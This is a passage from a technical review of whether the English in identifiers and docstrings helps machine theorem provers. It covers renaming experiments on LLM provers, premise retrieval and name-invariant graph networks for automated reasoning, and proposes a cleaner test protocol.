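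Another experiment in the same paper is more informative about English as training material. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of Lean Finder for the same number of steps, one with the 582,102 imitated user questions and one without. On test questions of the same kind, the version trained with the imitated questions ranked the right statement first 58.1% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the other version. On plain proof states, the scores were 8.8% and 8.7%. The added questions made the model much better at answering English questions but no better at finding premises for a formal goal. Both versions had also trained on other English text, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from a smaller initial amount.

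The developers also tested Lean Finder with formal statements as queries, after replacing a fifth of the tokens with random ones. It still put the right statement first 82.7% of the time. This suggests that a search can still work when many individual words are lost, if the rest of the statement is intact. However, the replacement affected both names and symbols, and the paper gives no score for undamaged statements.

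### Whether better search leads to more proofs

Finding the right premise helps a prover only if the prover can apply it. Gao and colleagues tested this with one prover, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had eight rounds to correct its errors. They gave it 100 graduate-level algebra problems from the FATE benchmark and changed only the search system.

| Search system | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
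| Lean State Search | 7 |
| Lean Finder | 12 |
| LeanSearch v2, single queries | 14 |
| INF-X-Retriever | 16 |
| LeanSearch v2, with planned queries | 20 |

Search clearly helped this prover, but the table is weaker evidence about the effect of English. Lean State Search, which searches with formal proof states, did worst of the five systems, but the systems also differ in their encoders, the libraries they search and when they supply results. For example, INF-X-Retriever and the planned version of LeanSearch v2 provide premises before the first attempt, while Lean Finder provides them only after a failed one.

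Lean Finder made much less difference to models trained specifically to write Lean proofs. Lu and colleagues tested two such models with and without its suggestions, allowing 32 attempts per problem. With the suggestions, Goedel-Prover's success rate rose from 57.7% to 58.2% on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 13.2% to 14.4% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 stayed at 50.0% on MiniF2F and rose from 14.5% to 18.3% on ProofNet.

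The measured effect of any change to the premise text depends on the choice of prover and problems. If a prover hardly benefits from having the right theorems in its prompt, removing their docstrings will hardly affect its score, even if the docstrings are informative.

### What a sound test needs

A test of the wording should vary only the text and keep the model, premises, goals and training examples the same. For a system like LeanPremise, researchers could remove the English in stages and train a separate copy of the encoder at each stage.

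| Text that the encoder receives | What the drop from the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| Docstring, theorem name and statement | |
| Theorem name and statement | The value of docstrings |
| Statement only | The value of theorem names |
| Statement with every constant consistently renamed to a random string | The value of the words inside statements |

The theorem's own name can be deleted, because the system returns an entry in a list and doesn't need the name to identify it. The constants inside the statement have to be replaced, because erasing them would recreate the problem with Passport's baseline, where the model could not distinguish one constant from another. The goals need the same replacements as the premises, or the encoder could no longer match goals to premises.

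Training a separate copy for each row matters because an encoder trained only with docstrings may do badly without them just because the input format has changed. A useful extra condition would give each theorem another theorem's docstring. If the scores stayed as high as with the right docstrings, the content of the docstrings could not explain the gain.

The test also has to be large enough. With 500 theorems and a success rate of about one third, chance alone gives each rate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found that one weakened version of LeanPremise proved slightly more theorems than the full one, 38.4% against 37.6%, and attributed the difference to noise. Counting the theorems that only one version proves is more sensitive than comparing success rates. If 30 of the 500 theorems were proved only with docstrings and 15 only without them, the rates would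 differ by just 3 points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. Each condition would still need several training runs, since Passport's results varied between identical runs.

Even a clear drop in performance would leave open whether the useful knowledge came from the library or from the encoder's pretraining. Repeating the whole test with encoders that start from random weights and train only on Lean would show whether the library's English helps a system that has learned no other English.

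## Testing provers on renamed mathematics

Retraining an encoder for every version of a library's text takes a lot of compute. An experiment that needs less is to take a trained prover, consistently rename the identifiers in its problems, and count how many it still solves. Renaming leaves every proof valid, so a prover that used only formal structure would do equally well on both versions. In symbols, *s*(ρ(*T*)) = *s*(*T*), where *s*(*T*) is the probability that one attempt at the statement *T* passes Lean's check and ρ is a consistent renaming. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) calls this property success invariance and defines it for all equivalent statements, not only renamed ones.

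A drop in performance after renaming has several possible causes. The prover may have relied on what the words mean, or the familiar names may have helped it recall a proof from its training data. It may also do badly because strings like `xq7` were rare in that data. Passport avoided this last problem by retraining its prover for each kind of input.

### The Obfuscated Natural Number Game

The Natural Number Game is an online tutorial in which players use Lean to build arithmetic from Peano's axioms, which describe the natural numbers through zero, a successor function that gives the next number, and induction. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tested five language models on 68 theorems from the game, on topics from addition to powers and inequalities.

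The game suits this purpose because it is small and closed. All the definitions and earlier theorems fit into one prompt, so a model doesn't have to remember any names from Mathlib. Proofs use basic tactics such as `rw`, which rewrites a goal with an equation, rather than powerful ones such as `simp`. Li wanted to measure what the paper calls architectural reasoning, the ability to prove theorems from local definitions, axioms and earlier results without help from the meanings of names.

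Li's program garbles the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems character by character. A noise level λ between 0 and 1 sets the probability *P* = λ^2.5, which is about 0.10 at λ = 0.4. The program swaps each character for a random one with probability *P*, then inserts new characters with probability 0.4*P*, then deletes characters with probability 0.3*P*.

The table shows the effect on `add_comm`, which has eight characters. If each character changes independently, the chance that the whole name stays unchanged is ((1 − *P*)(1 − 0.4*P*)(1 − 0.3*P*))⁸. The examples in the last column are invented and show only replacements.

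| Noise level | *P* | Characters replaced, on average | Chance that the name survives | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | `add_comm` |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 78% | `add_comm` |
| 0.4 | 0.101 | 0.8 | 24% | `adk_comm` |
| 0.6 | 0.279 | 2.2 | 1.4% | `aqd_cφmm` |
| 0.8 | 0.572 | 4.6 | 0.003% | `tdR_5zmu` |
| 1.0 | 1 | 8 | 0% | `wKβ7x2hq` |

At the highest level, only the approximate length of the original name remains, since 8 × 1.4 × 0.7 is about 7.8. At 0.2, most names of this length don't change at all, and at 0.4 a reader can still recognise nearly all of them.

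Each prompt contained the renamed definitions, the earlier theorems, the theorem to prove and a list of permitted tactics. The model returned a plan in English and a proof in Lean, and could not correct errors. Li ran every model five times on each theorem at each noise level, for a total of 2,040 attempts per model and 10,200 in all.

Li analysed the results with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between noise levels with the differences between repeated runs at the same level. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the noise level had no effect.

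| Model | Li's category | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.1573 | Below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Mathematical, with reasoning | 0.3077 | Below 0.0001 |

At the 0.05 significance level, renaming affected the accuracy of the two general models but not the other three, and it slowed all five. Li concludes that the general models rely on matching familiar words, while the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can work from structure alone.

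### Whether the reasoning models kept their accuracy

Li's abstract states that the reasoning models "maintain the same accuracy", which is a stronger claim than the p-values support. A p-value above 0.05 means the test did not detect a difference, and a small test can miss a real one. The paper plots the accuracy rates but doesn't list them, so its tables don't show how much any model's accuracy dropped.

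A reasoning model might lose several percentage points without the test detecting it. Five runs of 68 problems make 340 attempts at each noise level. If a model solves about half of the problems, each success rate has a standard error of up to √(0.25/340), or 2.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two levels is then up to 3.8 points, and a 95% interval extends up to 7.5 points either way. The true margin is probably narrower than this rough estimate, because a model tends to solve the same problems in every run.

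The evidence for a difference between the two groups of models is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4o's p-value (0.024) is below the significance threshold and GPT-5's (0.086) is above it, but Li would have had to compare their drops directly to show that renaming hurt GPT-4o more. Testing five models also makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.01, and then only Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a significant effect on accuracy. Combining the p-values of the three reasoning models by Fisher's method gives about 0.09, which neither establishes a drop nor rules one out.

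The analysis of variance treats the six noise levels as unordered groups. Three of them leave the names intact or nearly so, which can dilute an effect that appears only under heavy noise. A direct comparison of the original names with fully random ones would be easier to interpret.

Li noticed that partly garbled names sometimes did more harm than random ones, and suggests that leftover word fragments distract the models. This could be true, but the paper appears to use only one random renaming at each level, so an unlucky set of strings at one level would produce the same result.

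### Why the answers took longer

The slowdown is the most consistent result, but its cause is unclear. Li measured the time between sending a query and receiving the answer, and suggests that models need a longer search to work out an unfamiliar theory. A simpler explanation is that the renamed text takes more tokens. Tokenizers store common letter sequences as single tokens, so `add_comm` may take only two or three, while a random string of eight letters, digits and Greek symbols may take eight or more. A model writes one token at a time and repeats many names in its plan and proof, so the longer names take extra time even if the reasoning is the same.

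Token counts from another study suggest that renaming alone need not lengthen reasoning by much. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked language models to predict the output of short programs. Correct answers averaged 911 reasoning tokens with the original names and 925 with meaningless ones, an increase of less than 2%. For incorrect answers, the increase was about 3%. These were much smaller models on a different task, so we can't infer from these figures what happened in Li's experiment. The study does show that researchers can count reasoning tokens instead of timing the response. Counting copied names separately from other text would do more to distinguish the two explanations.

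### Arithmetic is recognisable without its names

Even with every name changed, the renamed theory has exactly the structure of ordinary arithmetic. In the game, two facts determine addition:

```lean
add_zero (a : MyNat) : a + 0 = a
add_succ (a b : MyNat) : a + succ b = succ (a + b)
```

After complete renaming, they might read:

```lean
wq3k (a : Rv) : jm a u0 = a
t8ze (a b : Rv) : jm a (hx b) = hx (jm a b)
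```

Anyone who has studied Peano arithmetic will probably recognise `jm` as addition, `u0` as zero and `hx` as the successor function. A model that recognises them can use everything it has learned about addition, including proofs of the same theorems elsewhere.

Li acknowledges this limitation but reports that no model mentioned Peano or tried to translate the new names back. This is weak evidence that the models didn't recognize the theory, because a model can use a familiar pattern without describing it, and the models were asked for a plan and a proof, not for comments on where the theory came from.

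Language models can identify familiar structures in ordinary code without informative names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues asked models to summarise programs and had GPT-4o score the summaries out of 100. For solutions to programming competitions, GPT-4o's own summaries scored 73.4 with the original names and 70.1 without them. These programs implement well-known algorithms, and most of their variable names are only one or two letters long. For larger classes with descriptive names, the score fell from 87.3 to 58.7. In one example, GPT-4o identified a Minesweeper game from the original code but described the renamed version line by line without recognising the game. Peano arithmetic resembles a well-known algorithm much more than a Minesweeper program, so replacing its names with random strings removes less information than it might seem to.

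Solutions to the game are also easy to find online. A model's accuracy may therefore drop after renaming because it can no longer recall proofs it memorised under the original names, rather than because it can no longer use the meaning of words like `add`.

Newer models have since replaced all five. *AIProver*, for example, already uses GPT-5.6 Sol. The accuracy results come from testing these models on 68 elementary theorems, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would do in algebra or topology.

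### Renamed variables in miniF2F

Olejniczak and colleagues used a larger set of problems, but their results don't isolate renaming. They started with the 488 competition problems in miniF2F and had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each. Most changes were algebraic or notational, such as turning *x*² into *x* · *x*, swapping the sides of an equation, or expressing divisibility as a remainder of zero. GPT-5.4 then renamed the variables and hypotheses in a fifth of these versions. 5,726 statements remained after manual checks and Lean proofs that each version was equivalent to its original.

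The provers did worse on the new versions. The table shows how often DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, run without written reasoning, found a proof in at least one of eight attempts. A random version is drawn at random for each problem.

| Part of miniF2F | Original statement | Random version |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 78.4% | 71.1% |
| Test | 61.7% | 59.7% |

When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, its success rate with a single attempt fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on the validation problems and from 58.0% to 53.4% on the test problems.

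These drops combine the effects of algebraic rewriting and renaming, and the paper does not score the renamed versions separately, so we can infer almost nothing about the effect of names. The 7.3-point drop on the validation problems could come entirely from rewriting, or entirely from renaming if renaming lowered the score by about 36 points on the fifth of versions it affected. Both extremes are implausible, but the averages don't rule out either. Olejniczak and colleagues have released their dataset, so someone could score the two groups separately.

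Even that score would measure only how a prover handles mild renaming. The instructions allowed GPT-5.4 to rename bound variables and hypotheses, such as `x` to `u` or `h` to `h1`, but required it to keep the theorem's name. Mathlib constants such as `Nat.Prime`, which contain most of the English in a formal statement, also stayed the same. A prover could perform equally well whether a variable is called `x` or `u` and still depend on the word `Prime`.

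The experiment shows that a prover's success can vary widely between versions of the same problem. For some problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed in all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewritten version. Because results on a single problem can differ this much, a test of renaming needs many problems and more than one set of new names.

### TaoBench changes the definitions too

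In *TAOBENCH*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger drops when they replaced Mathlib's definitions as well as its names. They took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many standard concepts from scratch. They paired each exercise with an equivalent statement that uses Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1 wrote these translations, and people with Lean experience checked them and corrected 33.

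Specialised provers had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the three general models at the bottom of the table had eight.

| Model | Solved with Tao's definitions | Solved with Mathlib's definitions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
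| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

The paper reports an average drop of roughly 26 percentage points (written as "26%") for the specialised provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without written reasoning. Their average success rate fell from 63.5% to 37.6%, so they lost about two fifths of the problems they could solve with Mathlib's definitions.

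This loss can't be attributed to names, because many of Tao's versions would be harder even for a prover that ignored names altogether. His definitions often have a different form from Mathlib's, so a proof may need different steps. Most of Mathlib's theorems about an object don't apply to a new version of it until someone proves them again. The prompts included what was needed to state each exercise, but not everything useful for proving it. Built-in tactics also help less. For instance, `omega` works with Lean's natural numbers but not with a type that an author has defined from scratch.

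In the same paper, Taylor and colleagues also tested the specialised provers on Tao's exercises without the accompanying definitions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 46 of the 150, compared with 74 when it had the definitions. Only 35 exercises need no local definitions, so it solved at least 11 without a definition that the statement uses. It may have inferred the definition from a name such as `IsCauchy`, memorised it from Tao's public files, or found a proof that didn't depend on the details. Repeating the test with the definitions renamed would help to separate these explanations.

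### Removed and misleading names in ordinary code

Researchers have compared kinds of renaming more systematically in ordinary programs than in formal proofs. The programming task closest to theorem proving is output prediction, in which a model receives a program and an input and has to work out the result.

Le and colleagues tested four models on 96 fairly complex solutions to programming competition problems. They used neutral placeholders, words from other fields, misleading names, and look-alike names made of nearly identical characters. The table gives the average share of correct answers over five runs.

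| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Other fields | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Look-alike names reduced every model's performance the most. They reveal as much about a program's purpose as `var1` and `var2` do, although placeholders such as `method1` also show what kind of item they name. Much of the extra drop probably comes from the difficulty of telling the names apart. Random strings could cause the same problem in a test of provers, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the prover needed the original words.

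Misleading names did less harm than neutral placeholders. GPT-4o lost less than a point with misleading names and more than seven with placeholders. The model may recognise that a name is wrong and ignore it, or misleading names may be easier to tell apart than placeholders. The results are also uncertain because they rest on few programs. A second dataset has only 37, so GPT-4o's drop there from 76.6% to 70.2% with placeholders amounts to between two and three programs.

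The same researchers tested whether names help models recall memorised answers. They changed the inputs so that each program should produce a new output, then counted how often a model gave the old one. For the competition programs, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These models had apparently memorised some answers along with the names in the code. Scores can therefore drop after renaming because the models no longer recall memorised answers, which strengthens the same concern about the Natural Number Game.

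Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested small models on 20 short functions from a study of human programmers, using many different prompts. The two strongest models coped well with meaningless names but not with misleading ones.

| Who predicted the output | Original | Meaningless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Human participants | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

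The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 58% to 38% on the ten JavaScript functions, but only from 70% to 65% on the ten Python functions. With so few functions, a few very confusing names could produce this result. The weakest models scored about 5% under every condition, so their results can't show whether names matter.

These experiments do not establish whether meaningless or misleading names generally harm performance more. The effect depends on the model, the programs and how the researchers chose the names. The experiments also show that a model may perform well under one kind of renaming but not another, so a test with random strings alone is incomplete.

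A smaller study suggests that a model may copy a misleading name even when it understands what the code does. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to turn deliberately obscured JavaScript back into readable code. The original program had misleading names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. Claude usually kept the wrong name, but in 15 of the 17 runs with this error it also described the force correctly in a comment or in its explanation. Telling it to verify the names didn't help in any of the nine runs where this was tried. When told to write a fresh implementation instead, it used the wrong names in only one run in five. When the code wasn't obscured, Claude corrected the names. The study covers only two programs, and its author scored the comments knowing which names were wrong. Still, the results suggest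 that tests of provers should count accepted proofs rather than look at the names in them.

### A protocol for a clean test

A clean test of a prover would change only the wording of names, but none of the published experiments described here does so. The following design combines their useful parts and avoids their main weaknesses.

Researchers would write several hundred new theorems and keep them unpublished until the test is over, so that no model can have memorised the proofs. The theorems should come from small, self-contained theories in several areas of mathematics, and each theory should define its own types. The prover should have the same definitions, earlier theorems and permitted tactics in every condition. This prevents the problem with TaoBench, where one version gave the prover access to much more of Mathlib. Each theorem also needs a reference proof, which Lean should still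 accept after the renaming program has changed the names in both the theorem and the proof. If Lean rejects it, the program has a bug.

**Names.** The prover attempts each theorem under three conditions.

| Condition | What replaces `add_comm` | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Baseline |
| Random | A random string with the same number of tokens | Removes the words |
| Misleading | Another real name from the theory, such as `mul_assoc` | Makes the words wrong |

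Token counts depend on the tokenizer, so each model needs its own random names. These should use ordinary letters, be easy to tell apart and contain no English words. For the misleading condition, researchers can shuffle the theory's own names among items of the same kind, which keeps the names familiar and the total length of the list unchanged. Symbols such as `+` also reveal what an operation is, so all three conditions should write `add a b`, or its renamed equivalent, instead of `a + b`. None of the conditions should include docstrings or comments.

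Each theorem needs several random renamings, perhaps five, so that one unlucky string has little influence. The models should have a generous token limit, because the strongest reasoning models tested by Le, Nguyen and Nguyen did far worse under tight limits, and a tight limit could turn slightly longer answers into failures. Researchers should record token counts rather than response times.

For each theorem, researchers subtract the success rate with the original names from the rate with random names, then average the differences and report a 95% interval. They do the same for misleading names. If the differences had a standard deviation of 30 points across theorems, the interval would extend about 7 points either way with 68 theorems and about 3 with 400. For several models at once, a mixed-effects logistic regression like the one Le, Nguyen and Nguyen used can account for differences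 in problem difficulty.

To claim that names make little difference, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If they choose 5 points, an interval from −3 to +2 supports the claim, while one from −9 to +1 is inconclusive, even though both include zero.

Adding a set of well-known public theorems would help measure memorisation. If renaming lowers the success rate by 12 points on these theorems but by only 4 on equally difficult new ones, most of the 12-point drop probably comes from memorised proofs.

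**Recognition.** After the proof attempts, researchers should ask each model in a separate conversation whether the renamed theory resembles one it knows. They can then compare its results on theories it did and did not identify. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to use a familiar pattern, so the test should also include theories that only look familiar. For example, change one of the rules for addition to

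*a* ∘ 0 = *a*,  *a* ∘ succ *b* = succ (succ (*a* ∘ *b*)).

This operation computes *a* + 2*b*. It is neither commutative (0 ∘ 1 is 2, but 1 ∘ 0 is 1) nor associative, but the equation (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* = (*a* ∘ *c*) ∘ *b* holds. The usual proof of this equation for ordinary addition combines associativity and commutativity, so it fails here, and the prover needs a separate argument by induction. A model that mistakes the operation for addition is likely to try the usual proof, which Lean will reject.

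## Building provers that cannot read names

Renaming tests measure how much an existing prover depends on names. A designer can prevent this dependence by building a model whose output cannot change when someone consistently renames the symbols. A model is name-invariant if *F*(ρ(*C*)) = *F*(*C*) for every consistent renaming ρ, where *F*(*C*) is the list of scores the model gives to a set of formulas *C*. This property comes from how the model receives its input, so it holds before and after training.

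Most name-invariant models guide automatic provers for first-order logic, a simpler language than Lean's. These provers assume that the conjecture is false, rewrite everything as clauses, and search for a contradiction. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The rewriting introduces new symbols. For example, "every *x* has a *y* greater than it" becomes *x* < *f*(*x*), where *f* is a new function that picks a suitable *y*. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) found that such symbols made up almost 40% of those in one large set of problems. Their names are generated automatically, so a model that learns a vector for each name can't learn much about them.

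### Turning formulas into an unlabelled graph

The network that Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban designed takes a graph as input. Here are two clauses about the natural numbers, where `s` is the successor function:

```
C1:  less(x, s(x))
C2:  ¬less(y, zero)
```

C1 means that every number is less than its successor, and C2 means that no number is less than zero. The graph has a node for each clause, each symbol and each term. Terms include variables, compound expressions such as `s(x)`, and literals, which are statements such as `less(x, s(x))` with or without a negation sign. This example has two clause nodes, three symbol nodes (`less`, `s` and `zero`) and six term nodes. All uses of a symbol share one node, and so do repeated copies of a term.

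Each clause has a link to each of its literals. Further links connect a symbol to the term built with it and to that term's arguments:

| Symbol | Term built with it | Arguments in order | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s` | `s(x)` | `x` | Plain |
| `zero` | `zero` | None | Plain |
| `less` | `less(x, s(x))` | `x`, `s(x)` | Plain |
| `less` | `¬less(y, zero)` | `y`, `zero` | Negated |

The table uses names so that people can read it, but the graph contains none. Like Lean's kernel, the program that builds the graph only checks whether two names are the same, so consistent renaming leaves the graph unchanged.

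Every node then gets a vector, which at first depends only on the kind of node. All function symbols start with the same vector, so the network can't yet distinguish `s` from `zero`, which counts as a function without arguments. In each round of message passing, every node receives its neighbours' vectors, multiplied by matrices learned in training, and combines them with its own vector to update it. A node can have any number of neighbours, so the network condenses the incoming vectors into summaries of fixed length, such as their average and maximum.

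After one round, `s` and `zero` have different vectors, because `s` received a message from an argument and `zero` did not. In the next round, this difference reaches the terms built with them. The network ran for five rounds, so a symbol's vector can reflect structure up to five links away. But if two symbols have exactly matching roles, their vectors stay equal however many rounds there are. For instance, if a problem states only that ∘ and • are both commutative, nothing in the graph distinguishes them.

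A network of this kind, trained only to choose useful formulas, can't learn anything from the English in a library because the graph it receives contains no names, docstrings or comments.

### Argument order and negation

The graph has to preserve the order of arguments, since `less(x, s(x))` is true and `less(s(x), x)` is false. The link for a term with two arguments stores them in order, and the network multiplies each position by a different matrix. A term with more arguments gets one link for each neighbouring pair, so *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) stores the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*). This loses some information, because the network receives the same links, (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*), for both *f*(*a*, *b*, *a*) and *f*(*b*, *a*, *b*). Olšák and colleagues consider this loss acceptable.

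The choice between a statement and its negation can be as arbitrary as a name. An author could have used `geq`, for "greater than or equal to", instead of `less`:

```
C1:  ¬geq(x, s(x))
C2:  geq(y, zero)
```

These clauses have the same content as before, with plain and negated literals swapped. The network handles the swap by giving `geq` the negative of the vector for `less`. If the vector for `less` is (0.3, −0.5), the vector for `geq` is (−0.3, 0.5). The literal in the original C1 is plain, so it receives 1 × (0.3, −0.5). The literal in the new C1 is negated, so it receives −1 × (−0.3, 0.5), which is the same message. All the clause and term vectors therefore stay the same.

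For this to work, the vector of a predicate (a symbol such as `less` that forms statements) must change sign whenever all its links do. It starts as the zero vector, which is its own opposite. The update for such a symbol is

*s*′ = tanh(*Ms* + *N* · red(*g* · *x*)),

where *s* is the old vector, *M* and *N* are learned matrices, *x* stands for the incoming messages, *g* is 1 or −1 for each link, and red condenses the messages. Since tanh(−*a*) = −tanh(*a*), reversing every *g* reverses *s*′, provided that red also changes sign. An ordinary maximum would not, because the largest of the numbers −*a* is minus the smallest *a*. The network therefore uses the maximum plus the minimum.

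### What the network could do in 2019

Olšák and colleagues tested their network's premise selection on DeepMath, a collection of 32,524 Mizar conjectures with about eight useful and eight useless premises each. It classified around 80% of the premises correctly, compared with 76.45% for simpler neural networks in an earlier study. The test is hard for methods that count shared symbols because the useless premises were picked with a nearest-neighbour method, which itself scores below 50%.

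The network also helped guide leanCoP, a small automatic prover (unrelated to Lean). After one round of training, leanCoP solved 1,322 test problems with the network, compared with 908 with decision trees that used hand-made features. Neither comparison isolates the effect of names, because the learning method changed too.

In another experiment, the network had to guess the names that had been left out of the graph. Unlike the models that predict a lemma's name from its statement, it had no names in its input to copy. It correctly guessed 65.27% of the symbols in conjectures and premises combined, and 70% (22,409 of 32,196) of those in conjectures alone. It named every symbol correctly in about one conjecture in six. Always guessing the most common symbol, the equals sign, would be right only about 3% of the time.

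The Mizar theorem with the label `XBOOLE_1:25` is one of the examples:

(*X* ∩ *Y*) ∪ (*Y* ∩ *Z*) ∪ (*Z* ∩ *X*) = (*X* ∪ *Y*) ∩ (*Y* ∪ *Z*) ∩ (*Z* ∪ *X*).

The network identified intersection and union correctly, each with a probability of about 0.75. Its second guess, at about 0.2, swapped them. The swapped version is also true, since it is the same equation with its sides exchanged.

Given a theorem about complex vector spaces, the network consistently predicted the names for real ones. The theorem states that *u* belongs to a subspace *W* exactly when *v* + *W* = (*v* − *u*) + *W*. It holds for both kinds of space, which differ in how vectors are multiplied by numbers, and the equation involves no such multiplication. Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban suggest that the network predicted the real names because the training data had more about real spaces. The version it produced is an actual Mizar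 theorem that was not in the training data. The predicted names are wrong, but a prover that treats the two cases alike can reuse a proof from one in the other.

These results support the concern about the Natural Number Game, that a model may still recognise a theory after its symbols are renamed. But they probably overstate how much a symbol's role alone reveals. The conjectures were split at random, so the same premises about union could appear in both training and test problems, and the network could have recognised them. It also had to be trained with the correct names as answers before it could produce a word like "union".

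### Guiding a prover through Mizar

*ENIGMA Anonymous* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of network inside E, one of the leading automatic provers. E keeps one set of clauses it has processed and another that is waiting. At each step it picks a waiting clause, combines it with the processed ones and adds the results to the waiting set. The waiting set grows quickly, so success depends on picking well. ENIGMA learns from earlier proofs which clauses tend to be useful, and in its usual mode it makes about half of the choices.

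The researchers compared the graph network with decision trees that replace each symbol by its number of arguments, so *h*(*g*(*a*)) and *h*(*h*(*a*)) both become f1(f1(f0)). The network preserves the difference because the two uses of *h* share a node. The trees recover some of this information from added statistics, such as how often the most frequent symbol occurs in a clause.

The table shows how many of 57,880 Mizar problems each version solved, with ten seconds per problem.

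| Guidance | Problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| E without learning | 14,966 | |
| Decision trees without names | 24,347 | 63% |
| Graph network without names | 23,262 | 55% |

The gains show that E can learn a great deal from past proofs without using names, but they don't show whether names would have helped further. The closest comparison is with the team's earlier decision trees, which used names. The new trees did better, but Jakubův and colleagues attribute this mainly to more thorough tuning and additional features, so guidance without names was probably about as good as guidance with them.

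The two methods often solved different problems. Adding one network strategy to the best tree strategy brought 2,045 more solutions. Twenty strategies together solved about 29,100 problems, including 2,109 that no method in an earlier large study had solved. Combining any twenty different strategies would produce some of this variety, so it isn't clear how much is due to leaving out names.

### Isabelle problems with inconsistent names

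In some datasets, names are too unreliable to use. Goertzel, Jakubův and colleagues (2022) adapted ENIGMA to problems from Sledgehammer, which translates Isabelle goals for outside provers. The translation can give one concept different names in different problems, so a model that relied on names would treat it as several concepts. The natural numbers may be `nat` in one problem and `nat2` in another, because Isabelle also has a function called `nat`. An empty list of pairs of natural numbers can appear as `nil_Pr1308055047at_nat`.

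The researchers used a name-free graph network to select premises and name-free decision trees to guide E, an automatic prover like CVC5 and Vampire. They tested the system on 13,818 problems held out of training, with 15 seconds for each.

| Prover | Isabelle's usual premise filter | Premises chosen by the network |
|---|---|---|
| E | 5,903 | 7,066 |
| Vampire | 6,454 | 7,118 |
| CVC5 | 7,051 | 7,372 |
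| E with ENIGMA | 7,139 | 7,395 |

The main result is a 25.3% gain, from 5,903 problems to 7,395. Much of it came from better premises, which also helped the other provers. Once E had the same premises, ENIGMA's guidance added 329 problems, or about 5%. CVC5 came within 23 problems of the full system without learned guidance of its own.

The final premise selector was not completely name-free. It learned a separate vector for each of 2,539 common types, so it could recognise those types from one problem to the next. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving each type its own unlabelled node, which would restore the invariance.

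### Do names teach the wrong lessons?

Fokoue, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving*, argue that names can do harm by teaching a model spurious correlations. Suppose that *f* means addition and *g* means subtraction in the training problems, but the two letters are swapped in new problems. A model that learned to apply commutativity whenever *f* appears will now apply it to subtraction. A name-invariant model must infer the role of each symbol from the formulas it is given.

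Their system, NIAGRA, also addresses a weakness of some earlier name-free models, which saved time by building a separate graph for each clause. In the example above, `less` would have separate, unconnected nodes in C1 and C2, with nothing to show that they represent the same relation. NIAGRA first builds a graph of all the starting clauses and computes a vector for each symbol. During the proof search it handles clauses separately, but each symbol starts with its vector from the full graph. The slow full-graph calculation therefore happens only once per problem.

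NIAGRA combines four models, each run with a different configuration of E for a quarter of the time. On MPTP, a set of 2,078 Mizar problems, it solved 75.5%, compared with 73.0% for Vampire and 63.7% for E. On TPTP, a collection of problems from many fields, it solved 82.1%, behind Vampire's 84.6%.

The researchers also removed the full graph and kept everything else:

| Training problems | Test problems | Separate clauses only | With the full graph |
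|---|---|---|---|
| MPTP | MPTP | 67.6% | 72.7% |
| TPTP | TPTP | 66.3% | 78.9% |
| MPTP | TPTP | 47.2% | 50.8% |
| TPTP | MPTP | 39.1% | 48.7% |

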